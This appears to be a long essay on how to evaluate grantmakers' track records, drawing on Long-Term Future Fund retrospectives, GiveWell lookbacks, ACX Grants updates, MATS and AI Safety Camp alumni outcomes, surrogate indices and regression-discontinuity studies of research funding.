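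Testing whether good reasoning leads to more hits would take a very long time. Suppose 5% of well-reasoned grants are hits, compared with 2% of poorly reasoned ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a funder would need nearly 600 grants in each group. The Long-Term Future Fund made a little over 820 grants in nine years. Detecting a difference in ordinary successes, such as 50% against 35%, would take only about 170 grants in each group, but it would not show that good reasoning also leads to more hits.

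## Looking back at grants one by one

Testing a funder's judgement eventually requires finding out what the grants produced. In a grant retrospective, an evaluator does this one grant at a time and compares each result with what the funder expected. She chooses a sample, recovers the original expectations, gathers evidence and sorts the results into categories. She also has to decide how to count grants she can find nothing about.

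A year before his experiments in comparing grants, Sempere reviewed Long-Term Future Fund grants one by one in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He covered the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He assessed 23 grants and left out five more, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Result | Grants | Money |
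|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

### Choosing the sample

Sempere reviewed whole rounds, which kept him from picking grants that he already knew had gone well or badly. GiveWell chooses individual grants for its retrospectives, which it calls lookbacks. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) explains that for the first two, GiveWell wanted grants that were large or otherwise important, had run long enough to show results, and could inform upcoming decisions.

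GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on its support for iron and folic acid supplements in India covered only a 2022 grant, because the pandemic had disrupted the earlier ones. That makes sense for learning how the programme works in normal times. But a donor judging GiveWell's record would want the disrupted grants included, since bad luck is part of any portfolio's results.

*How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed comparing 40 grants from ten large funders of foreign aid. Five of the funders took a hits-based approach and five relied on proven methods. A researcher would look at each funder's ten largest grants and pick two that probably had the most impact and two that seemed average. Two judges would then rank all 40 without knowing who had paid for them.

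Hiding the funders' names would have kept the judges from favouring an approach they already liked. But a sample chosen this way could not show how often hits occur. If one of a funder's ten largest grants was a hit and the researcher spotted it, hits would make up a quarter of that funder's sample instead of a tenth. The planners estimated that the study would take 70 hours and offered $2,000 for it. They gave up because most big foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that existed typically started after 2000.

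### Recovering what the funder expected

GiveWell can easily recover what it expected of a grant because it models the grant's cost-effectiveness before making it. Two or three years later, it updates the model with what it has learned and compares the results. New Incentives pays small sums to Nigerian caregivers who have their children vaccinated. GiveWell expected a $17 million grant to the organisation to prevent 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, mainly because the programme cost about $20 per child instead of $40. For a grant to Helen Keller Intl for vitamin A supplements, the estimate of deaths prevented fell from 2,200 to 450. Fewer Nigerian children were deficient than GiveWell had thought, and more would have received supplements anyway.

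The model's inputs are separate, so a reader can see which guess was wrong and whether luck played a part. For example, GiveWell thinks New Incentives' costs fell partly because Nigeria's currency lost value, and that part of the fall isn't evidence about anyone's judgement.

Nobody counted the deaths prevented in either case. GiveWell checked enrolment, costs and newer research, but its revised figures still come from a model, which can contain mistakes. Twelve days after publishing the two lookbacks, GiveWell found an error in one of them and corrected its estimate of the deaths prevented by all its funding for New Incentives from about 27,000 to about 45,000.

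Sempere had much less to work with, because he could see only the fund's published reasons and not the applications. He asked whether each grant had achieved the purpose stated in its write-up, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. With no forecasts on record, hindsight could easily have affected his answers.

### Gathering evidence

For most grants, Sempere briefly searched Google and two internet forums. When Robert Miles received $39,000 for his videos on AI safety, they averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. If the fund paid the same amount each year, it spent $78,000 for 963,000 views, or about 8 cents per view (Sempere wrote 7). Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value depended mainly on whether viewers became researchers or donors, which was hard to measure.

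Another grant paid $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told Sempere that the money had kept the centre open until 2020, and that the centre had since supported itself and moved its events online. Sempere judged the grant to have been as successful as expected, though he found it hard to assess without knowing Russian and relied largely on the organiser's account.

A grantee's own data can mislead even when the grantee follows a careful plan. GiveWell discovered how few people were using the chlorine dispensers it funded only because it had also funded a separate study in Kenya that covered some of the same areas. That study found much lower use than the charity's monitoring had. GiveWell then paid an independent group to repeat the charity's survey in the same places.

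Most of the gap seems to have come from staff departing from the written procedure, for example in how they chose households or read the chlorine test. GiveWell counted three or four such biases. Their effects multiply, so four errors that each inflate a figure by 30% would nearly triple it. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) lists three independent data sources, as well as interviews, for its lookback on malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

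### Grants that leave no trace

Sempere's success rate depends heavily on how one counts the six grants about which he found very little. If the first two categories in his table count as successes, at least 11 of the 23 grants succeeded. The next table shows the rate under different assumptions about the rest.

| Assumption | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| All six failed | 48% | 41% |
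| Leave the six out | 65% | 63% |
| All six succeeded | 74% | 76% |
| All six failed, as did the five he did not assess | 39% | 33% |
| All eleven of these succeeded | 79% | 81% |

The six grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the other 17, so assuming the six failed lowers the success rate more when grants are weighted by dollar amount.

Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate" without explaining how he got it. He may have meant the share by money, which is 41% if all six failed. Or he may have counted only the six grants that beat expectations, which are 35% of the 17 with a known result.

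Leaving out the missing grants amounts to assuming that they did about as well as the others. Sempere at first suspected that they had failed, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, provides more evidence on why grantees go quiet. It has funded work in science, politics, animal welfare and AI safety. The 40 first-round grantees listed in *ACX Grants Project Updates* (Alexander, 2022) had all replied after a year. When he asked again for *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (Alexander, 2025), 13 of those 40 and 4 of the 33 second-round grantees sent nothing.

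Many people told Alexander that his request had gone to their spam folder. He says that one grantee who didn't respond, the Good Science Project, had influenced Congress with its proposals for reforming medical research funding. Another was running an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. He could find no sign of any work by two others.

An evaluator can improve on guessing by choosing a few of the grants with unknown outcomes at random and following up until she learns what happened. If she followed up on three of Sempere's six and found that two had succeeded, her best estimate would be that four of the six had. The overall rate would then be 15 out of 23, or 65%. Three is a very small sample, but choosing it at random avoids the self-selection that occurs when grantees decide whether to reply to a general request.

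### What "as expected" means for a long shot

Suppose a $100,000 grant has a 10% chance of producing a benefit worth $5 million and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected value is $500,000, but the only possible results are $5 million and nothing, so the grant can never turn out "as expected" in that sense. If "expected" instead means the most likely result, the grant has a 90% chance of turning out as expected, because the most likely result is that it produces nothing.

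Sempere avoided this problem by judging grants against their stated purposes. But his success rate measures how often grantees did roughly what they set out to do, not how often the fund got a hit. He found the rate intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was that results this good meant the fund was taking too little risk.

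The table supports neither conclusion, because it does not show how large the successes were. A single grant could account for 99% of the value. One reader suggested adding a category for grants that did far better than expected.

Counting the grants that did better or worse than expected leaves out the size of each difference. In GiveWell's first two lookbacks, one grant did better than expected and one did worse. GiveWell had expected the two to prevent a total of 6,500 deaths, but its revised estimates add up to 8,350.

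### A video game that never appeared

In July 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. About two years later, a critic searched for the game and found no sign of it. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020. He also doubted that a finished game would have been worth the money, because Miles had already explained the problem clearly in his videos.

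The fund manager who evaluated the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it today. He had recommended it when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find. He added that most early-stage ventures produce nothing, and that $100,000 would pay for only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates.

Another manager believed the developer had worked the promised hours. The fund required progress reports every six months but had not made payment conditional on results. He thought agreeing on such conditions could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application.

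One commenter separated the critic's two complaints. A funder can reasonably gamble on a game changing people's minds, since that is hard to predict. It should be much easier to predict whether a paid developer will produce a game at all, so frequent failures of that kind would suggest that the fund vetted its applicants badly.

Even a finished game might have been hard to evaluate. Two managers disagreed about the value of an existing game that was popular online, in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. One didn't know of anyone who had started working on AI safety because of it. The other knew several people who had learned safety ideas from it, and guessed that the game was worth more than $100,000.

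The critic said he had found numerous other cases, many of them worse, but he did not publish a list or count. He chose this one because the grantee was a company rather than an individual. Examining a grant chosen this way can uncover a mistake but not establish how common such mistakes are.

### Why Open Philanthropy stopped tracking every grant

Open Philanthropy originally expected to publish an in-depth review of each grant's performance. By the time it published *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018), it had changed its mind. It had found that tracking each grant closely taught it little because so many were long shots.

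Its staff instead spoke to grantees about every six months and recorded updates, lessons and impact. An update is news that raises or lowers the grant's expected impact, a lesson is something that changes how the investigator thinks about giving, and impact is how the grant has made the world better or worse. If a grant with a 50% chance of working fails, the investigator records an update but may not have learned a lesson. A grant that meets its objectives usually counts as a positive update, because the funder had been unsure that it would. Sempere might have rated the same grant as merely meeting expectations.

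One grant was meant to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, but it helped only 58. Open Philanthropy learned that American farmers were less interested than it had thought and decided not to renew the grant. After the grant ended, two of the participating farms obtained 59 visas for Haitian farmers, which a review on the closing date would have missed.

That reasoning applies to single grants, not to patterns across a portfolio. But outsiders would have struggled to spot a pattern, because the organisation prioritised publishing unusually clear lessons and successes. One example was its $3 million for campaigns against battery cages, which won pledges affecting about 225 million hens. Davis acknowledged that much or all of that success may have been inevitable after earlier pledges that it had not funded.

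### What Scott Alexander learned from his grantees

Alexander published an entry on almost every grant, including the failures. In the first follow-up, grantees rated their own progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. The average was 6.5. Of the 33 ratings he published, 24 were above 5 and five were below it. Alexander thought applicants might have underestimated their chances, they might be exaggerating their progress, or things might really have gone better than expected, but it's impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

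Early ratings can also go out of date. A team building software to check the design of drug trials gave itself 10 out of 10 in 2022. After the release of the language model GPT-4, the team switched to AI safety research.

Some results were hard to classify even after three years. One grant supported a ballot proposal for Seattle's primary elections to use approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival system on the ballot, and voters chose it instead. Alexander asked whether this was a success, but at the end of the same post he listed the rival system among his grantees' accomplishments.

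He was most impressed by the lobbying groups, but suspected that lobbyists might just be better than scientists at sounding successful. Scientists could show him published papers, but he found it hard to tell whether anything useful had changed as a result. An evaluator who relies on grantees' reports may therefore favour whole fields whose members describe their work well.

As a rough check on the programme, Alexander valued its start-ups at $50 million. An early investor might own 5% of them, a stake worth $2.5 million. Only about a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be start-ups, so if the charitable projects had done equally well, they would be "worth" another $10 million. The two rounds had cost about $3 million. He did not treat this as a real estimate, partly because much of the start-ups' value came from one company. He leaned towards continuing, and *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025)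 announced 42 more grants from 654 applications.

### Ranking past grants with a language model

Reviewing hundreds of small grants by hand is expensive. In the discussion of the video game, one commenter thought it reasonable to spend 2% to 8% of the Long-Term Future Fund's budget on evaluation. For a typical $40,000 grant, that is $800 to $3,200, which would pay for a search like Sempere's but not an independent survey like GiveWell's.

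In 2026, Manifund tried the cheaper method of asking Claude Cowork, an AI agent made by Anthropic, to look through its past regrants and rank the best ones in hindsight. Manifund thought the agent did a pretty good job, and included its first five choices and its eighth among the "top hits" in a fundraising post. Manifund estimated that one of these hits had repaid the whole regranting programme.

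Manifund's approval is weak evidence that the ranking was accurate, because the agent may have read the same public praise as the staff. Manifund could have tested this by having people rank a sample of the grants from the same evidence, with the names removed, before seeing the agent's answers.

A ranking like this also needs a complete list of grants, a source for every claim, and a category for grants with too little evidence. Without that category, the agent is likely to put quiet grantees near the bottom, counting missing information as failure. Somebody should check a random sample of entries against their sources, including some low-ranked ones, because an overlooked hit would be among those.

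The evaluator should then repeat the ranking with the grants in a different order and the instructions reworded. Two random selections of ten grants from 100 would share one grant on average, so if the agent's two top tens shared eight, its rankings would be fairly consistent. The agent could still make the same mistake every time, so a model from another company should rank the grants too. A second model is especially important here because one of Manifund's hits was a grant to a researcher whose organisation later studied the welfare of an Anthropic model. Even an accurate ranking would give only the order of the grants, so it could not show whether the best one was worth more than the cost of the whole programme.

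### Why reviews stay private

Sempere published his totals and two sample assessments but kept the rest private. He thought that most grantees had taken risky bets with a high expected value, and that publicly calling their grants failures might make them feel worse or lead others to treat them badly. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake would hurt the grantee most. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and some found it useful, but other readers cannot check which grants he called failures or why.

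Some grantees want privacy for tactical reasons. One told Alexander that his political career was going well but that it would be unwise to say more in public, and others asked him to wait until after an election. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund mostly blamed a lack of time. The fund had commissioned some retrospective work, but one manager said they were unhappy with the results.

A funder has reason to withhold names and details to protect individuals, but it can still publish its categories, its rules for assigning them, and the number of grants with missing results. Removing names may not protect people in a small field where colleagues can recognise a project from its description. In that case, a second evaluator could assess the same grants from the private file and publish only how often she agreed with the first.

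A funder can also tell applicants from the start that it will publish a short assessment. Sempere refused to use personal information that people had given him without expecting an evaluation, and a clear warning would remove this problem for future grants. The warning might also deter some of the people a speculative funder most wants to attract. GiveWell names its grantees, but they are large charities, so a disappointing lookback does not hurt one person's job prospects.

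## Early signs used in place of final results

When a grant's final result is years away or hard to observe, evaluators often use a leading indicator, an early, measurable result that stands in for it. A funder that wants safer AI systems might count papers, or check whether the people it trained now work in AI safety.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial would have to run for years before enough patients died to compare two drugs. They may instead measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size. Relying on a surrogate can lead to serious mistakes, as when regulators approved drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they wrongly believed the drugs would also reduce deaths.

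### What a valid indicator must do

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict standard. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. In effect, once an evaluator knows the surrogate, learning who received the treatment should tell her nothing more about the final result. For a grant, this means:

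P(final result | indicator, grant) = P(final result | indicator, no grant)

Suppose a published paper is used as an early sign of an important discovery. Among researchers who publish, those with and without a grant must be equally likely to make an important discovery, and the same must hold among researchers who don't publish.

With grants, the assumption that fails most often is that the grant affects the final result only through the indicator. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, after a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, he recalls that personal grants eased his worries about money and encouraged him because somebody had bet on him. A count of his papers would not have measured either effect. A grant can also raise the indicator without improving the final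 result, for instance if a researcher splits one study into three papers.

In 2019, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many early measures into a surrogate index, a prediction of the final result. Including more measures makes it more plausible that the treatment affects the final result only through those measures, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains.

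To build an index, an analyst starts with past cases whose early and final results are both known, and estimates how often each early result led to success. She then applies those rates to people with and without the new treatment. Here is an invented example for a research grant:

| Position after two years | Chance of an important discovery later | Grantees | Similar people without grants |
|---|---|---|---|
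| Published, and others built on the work | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Published only | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Published nothing | 1% | 30% | 40% |

The index is 8.3% for grantees (0.3 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 1%) and 6.4% for the others, so the grant appears to raise the chance of an important discovery by 1.9 percentage points.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the conditions for such an estimate to hold. Besides Prentice's condition, the people with and without grants must be alike at the start, as they would be in a randomised experiment, and the link between early and final results must be the same now as in the past cases. The last condition is doubtful in AI safety, where a paper's importance can depend on how AI systems are built that year.

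Even when a grant affects the final result only through the early measures, unmeasured factors that influence both can bias the estimate. Talented researchers publish more and also discover more, so past data will exaggerate how much an extra paper contributes to a discovery. An early measure can even rise while the final result gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For example, a training programme could place more people at leading AI companies and still increase the danger from AI if enough of them worked on making AI systems more powerful.

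Businesses can check their indexes because they eventually see the final result. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index of early results with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's effect. But a policy based directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice, so the index's statistical link between early and later results mattered.

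A cruder approach is to multiply the early result by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls one version of this an "autosurrogate". AI safety funders do something similar when they multiply the number of people they trained by a guess at what a researcher is worth. But they have no past cases to estimate the factor from.

### When hits are rare

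When hits are rare, even an indicator that tracks them fairly well will mostly flag grants that are not hits. If 5% of 1,000 grants are hits, and the indicator flags 80% of the hits and 20% of the rest, it will flag 40 hits and 190 other grants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 10 |
| Other grants | 190 | 760 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged grants, or about 17%, are hits. Catching every hit would raise this share only to 21%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise it to 46%. A funder looking for a better indicator should therefore worry more about what makes ordinary grants look impressive than about missed hits.

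The indicator is still useful for deciding which grants to renew. A funder that renewed only the flagged grants would drop 77% of its portfolio and keep 80% of its hits.

The indicator is much less useful for comparing funders. It flags 23% of the grants in the portfolio above and would flag 26% for a funder with twice as many hits. An evaluator would need about 3,200 grants from each funder to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 430 from each if she could observe the hits themselves. The weaker funder could also overtake the stronger one without producing more hits. If its unsuccessful grantees became slightly better at looking successful, so that the indicator flagged 25% of them, its flagged share would rise to 28%.

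### Indicators for research

Funders of research mostly rely on five kinds of early result, each of which a grantee can inflate.

| Indicator | What it measures | How a grantee can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Whether the grantee finished something and, for journals and conferences, whether reviewers accepted it | Choose safe topics, or split one study into several papers |
| Citations | Whether other researchers noticed the work | Trade citations with friends, or pick a fashionable subject |
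| Adoption | Whether others use the tool, test or idea | Count downloads, or persuade a company to announce a test that changes none of its decisions |
| Careers | Whether the people supported now work in the field | Admit people who were going to join anyway, or define the field broadly |
| Follow-on funding | Whether another funder thinks the work is worth paying for | Approach funders who tend to copy the first one |

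Of the early signs, adoption is usually closest to the final result. In the earlier example, a test for deception by AI systems would reduce risk through its use by leading companies, whereas a much-cited paper about the test might change nothing. But adoption can take years, so evaluators often use citations instead.

Citations are a poor guide to the unusual research that speculative funders often want to support. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted a paper as novel if its references included a combination of journals that no earlier paper had made, taking into account how difficult each combination was to make. They applied this measure to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 across all disciplines.

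Novel papers varied more in how many citations they received, and the papers that cited them also tended to be highly cited. When citations were counted over less than five years, novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. According to VoxEU's *Bias against novelty in science*, they had a significantly higher chance of being big hits only when the researchers counted citations over at least nine years, while standard indicators typically cover two or three.

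Judging papers by journal prestige does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers typically appeared in journals with a lower than expected Impact Factor, the average number of citations a journal's articles receive.

An evaluator who counted citations after three years could thus rank a speculative portfolio below a conventional one even if the speculative one contained more eventual hits. The Long-Term Future Fund lasted only nine years, so almost none of its grants had reached the age at which novel papers pulled ahead. The delay may be shorter in AI, where researchers share drafts online before publication, but we can't tell from papers published in 2001. An unusual mix of references is also only a rough sign of an original idea.

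### Where MATS alumni went

AI safety funders spend heavily on training, so trainees' careers are among their main indicators. MATS pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or internship (49%) or independently (29%). The share among all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who did not reply were doing such research, to 90%, if all of them were.

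Of the respondents, 68% also said they had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on the internet forum LessWrong. MATS reported that 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but this figure combines those who saw a faint possibility with those who held a strong belief. In answer to a separate question, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

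Only 1.4% of the MATS alumni who responded said they worked on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni who did such work replied in September 2024, after MATS had compiled its statistics. Including them would raise the figure to 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS kept the lower figure because several other alumni had also replied late, but the difference shows that a few missing answers can hide an unwelcome outcome.

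MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The write-up gives no response rate. It says engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. It breaks down outcomes by cohort for 106 respondents. Across all cohorts, about 64% of these respondents had published since MATS and 33% had a paper at a top conference. In the two latest cohorts, 36% had published, compared with 77% in the earlier ones, but this may just be because the latest cohorts had had less time.

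The employment figures are less credible. By the same calculation, about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap heavily or somebody miscoded the answers. The accompanying text gives a lower range of "50–80%+" for AI safety organisations.

When alumni described how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The type of benefit matters to a funder because better skills can add to the research that gets done, while a better résumé may only help one capable applicant get a job that another would have taken.

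While recruiting for its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported that it had supported 446 fellows and that about 80% of alumni now worked directly in AI safety or security. Another MATS advertisement limited the 80% to people who had finished before 2025. In both versions, the figure includes people who would have entered the field without MATS. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done otherwise, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment. Scholars could give several answers, and they were guessing. Comparing their careers with those of rejected applicants would be a stronger test of the programme's effect.

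### How many researchers AI Safety Camp produced

AI Safety Camp, a 2019 grantee of the Long-Term Future Fund, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess its impact. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) used a survey, which drew only 24 replies, about 10% of all participants. They also traced the careers of 101 people who had attended the fourth to sixth camps. The career data did not depend on who chose to reply, but they still had to decide which people the camp had changed.

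| Way of counting new researchers | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| Of those, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, and plausibly changed course | 8 of 101 | 8% |
| Told the survey that the camp was pivotal | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| The same four, assuming the camp converted nobody else | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

The 21 first publications were observed directly. They exclude camp projects and work that followed from them. The other rows depend on someone's opinion of what the camp caused. Holton, who led the assessment, had expected almost everyone to be heading into AI safety already and was surprised by how many credited the camp. He estimated the conversion rate at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

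At that rate, with about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost $6,000 to $60,000. The assessment's summary gives only the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000. That is less than the $53,000 the Long-Term Future Fund typically paid for a year of training, although the camp reaches people at an earlier stage. Using the highest and lowest rates in the table would widen the full range to about $2,900 to $187,000.

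Arb's directors had attended the camp and had friends in the community, and they and the organisers could comment on the draft. But a fully independent evaluator would have found it just as hard to judge who had changed course. Holton and Yagudin also assumed that more AI safety research is good, and they could not assess its quality. If a few researchers produce most of the value, counting new ones is a poor way to judge whether the camp was worth its cost.

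### Asking people what influenced them

A funder can also ask people already in the field what brought them there. In 2020, Open Philanthropy ran an invitation-only survey of 217 people, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, wrote that most of the influences it captured probably dated from 2015 to 2018, and that it mainly recorded success stories.

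Before the survey, he and his colleague thought a few efforts might have had more than 100 times as much impact on respondents as the rest. The answers suggested a much flatter distribution. This is some evidence that influence on people's careers is not very heavy-tailed, but people may find it hard to express a hundredfold difference when dividing up credit for their own lives.

The shares of credit also depended on which influences the survey counted. Among the organisations, writings and groups it listed, organisations received 60% to 70%. On a different measure that included conversations with particular people, organisations received roughly 40% and those people 30%.

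Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023, and the published table covers 329 people. These people listed their four most important influences without prompting, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. They named university groups most often (25%), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20%). Only six people named MATS, but most of the influences dated from 2020 to 2022, and MATS began in the winter of 2021–22.

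The team found some of its respondents through the programmes it funded, and respondents may have thought of those programmes because the funder was asking. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges both problems and says the team tries to correct for them.

Even with better sampling, the 60% would not be a success rate, because the survey leaves out people who attended the same programmes and went into other fields. Suppose 60% of everyone who considered a career in AI safety had joined a university group, and the groups had no effect on who entered the field. Then 60% of those who entered would still have belonged to a group, and many might sincerely credit it.

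Donors can also count a success more than once when several programmes contributed to it. Hobbhahn says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and stresses how much the personal grants mattered. AI Safety Camp's organisers count two Apollo founders among their alumni. All three may have been necessary, but a donor who gave each full credit would count Apollo three times.

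## Comparing funded applicants with those narrowly rejected

Rejected applicants can show what might have happened to a funder's grantees without the money. But comparing all grantees with all rejected applicants is misleading, because the funder chose the applicants who looked strongest, and they would probably have done better even without the money.

Regression discontinuity avoids much of this problem by comparing only applicants close to the funding cut-off. It works when a funder scores applicants and funds those above a certain score. If the cut-off is 70, an applicant with 71 points is probably about as good as one with 69, so the grant should be the only important difference between them.

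Suppose that three years after a funder used this cut-off, 60% of the people it funded work in AI safety, compared with 25% of those it rejected. Part of this 35-point gap exists because stronger applicants were more likely to enter the field anyway. Among the rejected applicants, the share working in the field rises with their scores and reaches 40% just below the cut-off. Among the funded applicants, the share is 49% just above the cut-off and also rises with their scores. The estimated effect of the grant is the jump from 40% to 49%, or 9 points.

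### Measuring the jump

To estimate the jump, an analyst fits a separate line to the applicants on each side of the cut-off:

outcome = a + τ × F + b × (score − cut-off) + d × F × (score − cut-off) + error

*F* is 1 for applicants at or above the cut-off and 0 for those below it. At the cut-off, both terms that contain the score are zero, so *a* is the expected outcome for someone who just misses and *τ* is the effect of the grant. The slope of the line is *b* below the cut-off and *b* + *d* above it.

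The analyst also has to decide how far from the cut-off to look. A narrow band of scores keeps the two groups similar but contains few applicants. Widening the band adds applicants, but if the relationship between scores and later outcomes is curved, fitting straight lines can produce a false jump at the cut-off or hide a real one.

The method assumes that nobody can choose which applicants end up just above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 70 and a manager can raise a favourite's score from 69 to 71, the funded group will include people who may do well for reasons other than the grant. Unusually many scores just above the cut-off and unusually few just below it suggest that this has happened. Analysts also check whether the two groups had similar careers before they applied, but this can reveal only recorded differences.

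The other assumption is that only funding changes at the cut-off. If successful applicants also get a mentor, or a title that impresses employers, the jump in outcomes measures the combined effect of the funding and those other benefits.

### When rejected applicants find money elsewhere

Some rejected applicants will get a grant from another funder. Suppose 30% of those just below the cut-off do so, while 95% of those just above it end up with money, because a few turn the grant down. If the outcome jumps by 13 points at the cut-off, the adjusted estimate is:

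effect of having money = jump in outcome ÷ jump in share with money = 13 ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 20 points

Statisticians call this a fuzzy regression discontinuity. The adjusted figure applies to applicants who get the money only if they pass the cut-off, and it rests on the assumption that passing affects them only through the money.

A donor who is judging the funder should use the smaller figure, 13 points, because it measures what this funder's decision changed. The 20 points measure the effect of money on an applicant. Grants from other funders are part of the counterfactual, so the donor should not adjust for them.

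The distinction matters for the best-known result on research grants. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2000. They estimated that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. A typical applicant would therefore have published about 14 papers in that time without the grant.

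Jacob and Lefgren thought the small effect was consistent with a competitive funding market, in which good scientists rejected by the NIH can often find another funder. If their data missed some of this other money, the estimate understates the effect of research funding, though it may still be a fair estimate of the effect of the NIH's own decisions.

### Grants to small energy firms

Small firms seem to have fewer alternatives. The US Department of Energy gives early-stage grants of about $150,000 to companies with new technologies, through the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the department's rankings of applicants and found that a grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. A working version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), found that this chance rose from 10%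 to 19%, and that the share of firms earning any revenue rose from 52% to 63%. Its data covered 7,436 firms, although rankings existed only from 1995.

The department's procedure suits the method unusually well. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and a separate office decides how many awards to make. The officials do not know the cut-off when they rank, so they cannot move a favourite just above it.

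Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, studied competitions that averaged 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. Because they were too small to study individually, she pooled many of them and measured each firm's rank relative to the cut-off in its own competition. A funder that runs many small rounds could do the same.

The effect on patents is much less certain. The 2019 report estimates that a grant raised a firm's patents, weighted by later citations, by about 250%. The US National Academies describe the 2017 paper as finding an increase of at least 30%. A funder would judge the value of the grants very differently depending on which figure it used.

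Investors might have been responding to the honour of winning rather than to what the firm did with the money. Howell considered this unlikely because the department's rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so an award gave investors little information about a firm's quality. Santoleri et al. tested this more directly in a European programme that gave some firms a quality label but no money, and found that the label alone did not improve their performance.

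Of the main studies, Howell's is the most encouraging for funders that make small, early grants. These grants had a larger effect on young firms, and their effect on patents shrank by 20% with each award a firm had already won. Later-stage grants of up to $1 million had no detectable effect on firms' growth, but this finding is weaker because each competition had too few applicants to use the cut-off. Almost 40% of the early winners also never applied for the larger grant, and these were disproportionately firms that had raised venture capital.

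In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell describes a later study that used the same method to compare two kinds of grant competition. The US Air Force ran competitions on narrow topics alongside open ones in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition raised the chances that the military would adopt the technology and that the firm would raise venture capital, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on either. The open competitions attracted different firms, but their awards also had larger effects among firms that entered both kinds.

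This gives some support to speculative funders that accept applications on any subject. EA Funds, the organisation behind the new Transformative AI Fund, expects a meaningful share of its best grants to be projects it would not have known to ask for.

### Later funding without better research

The Dutch government's main research funder gives early-career grants of €250,000 to recent PhD graduates, choosing applicants strictly in order of their scores. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked non-winners across its competitions.

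| Later result | Just below the cut-off | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. But their publications, citations and h-index, which combines the two, did not jump at the cut-off.

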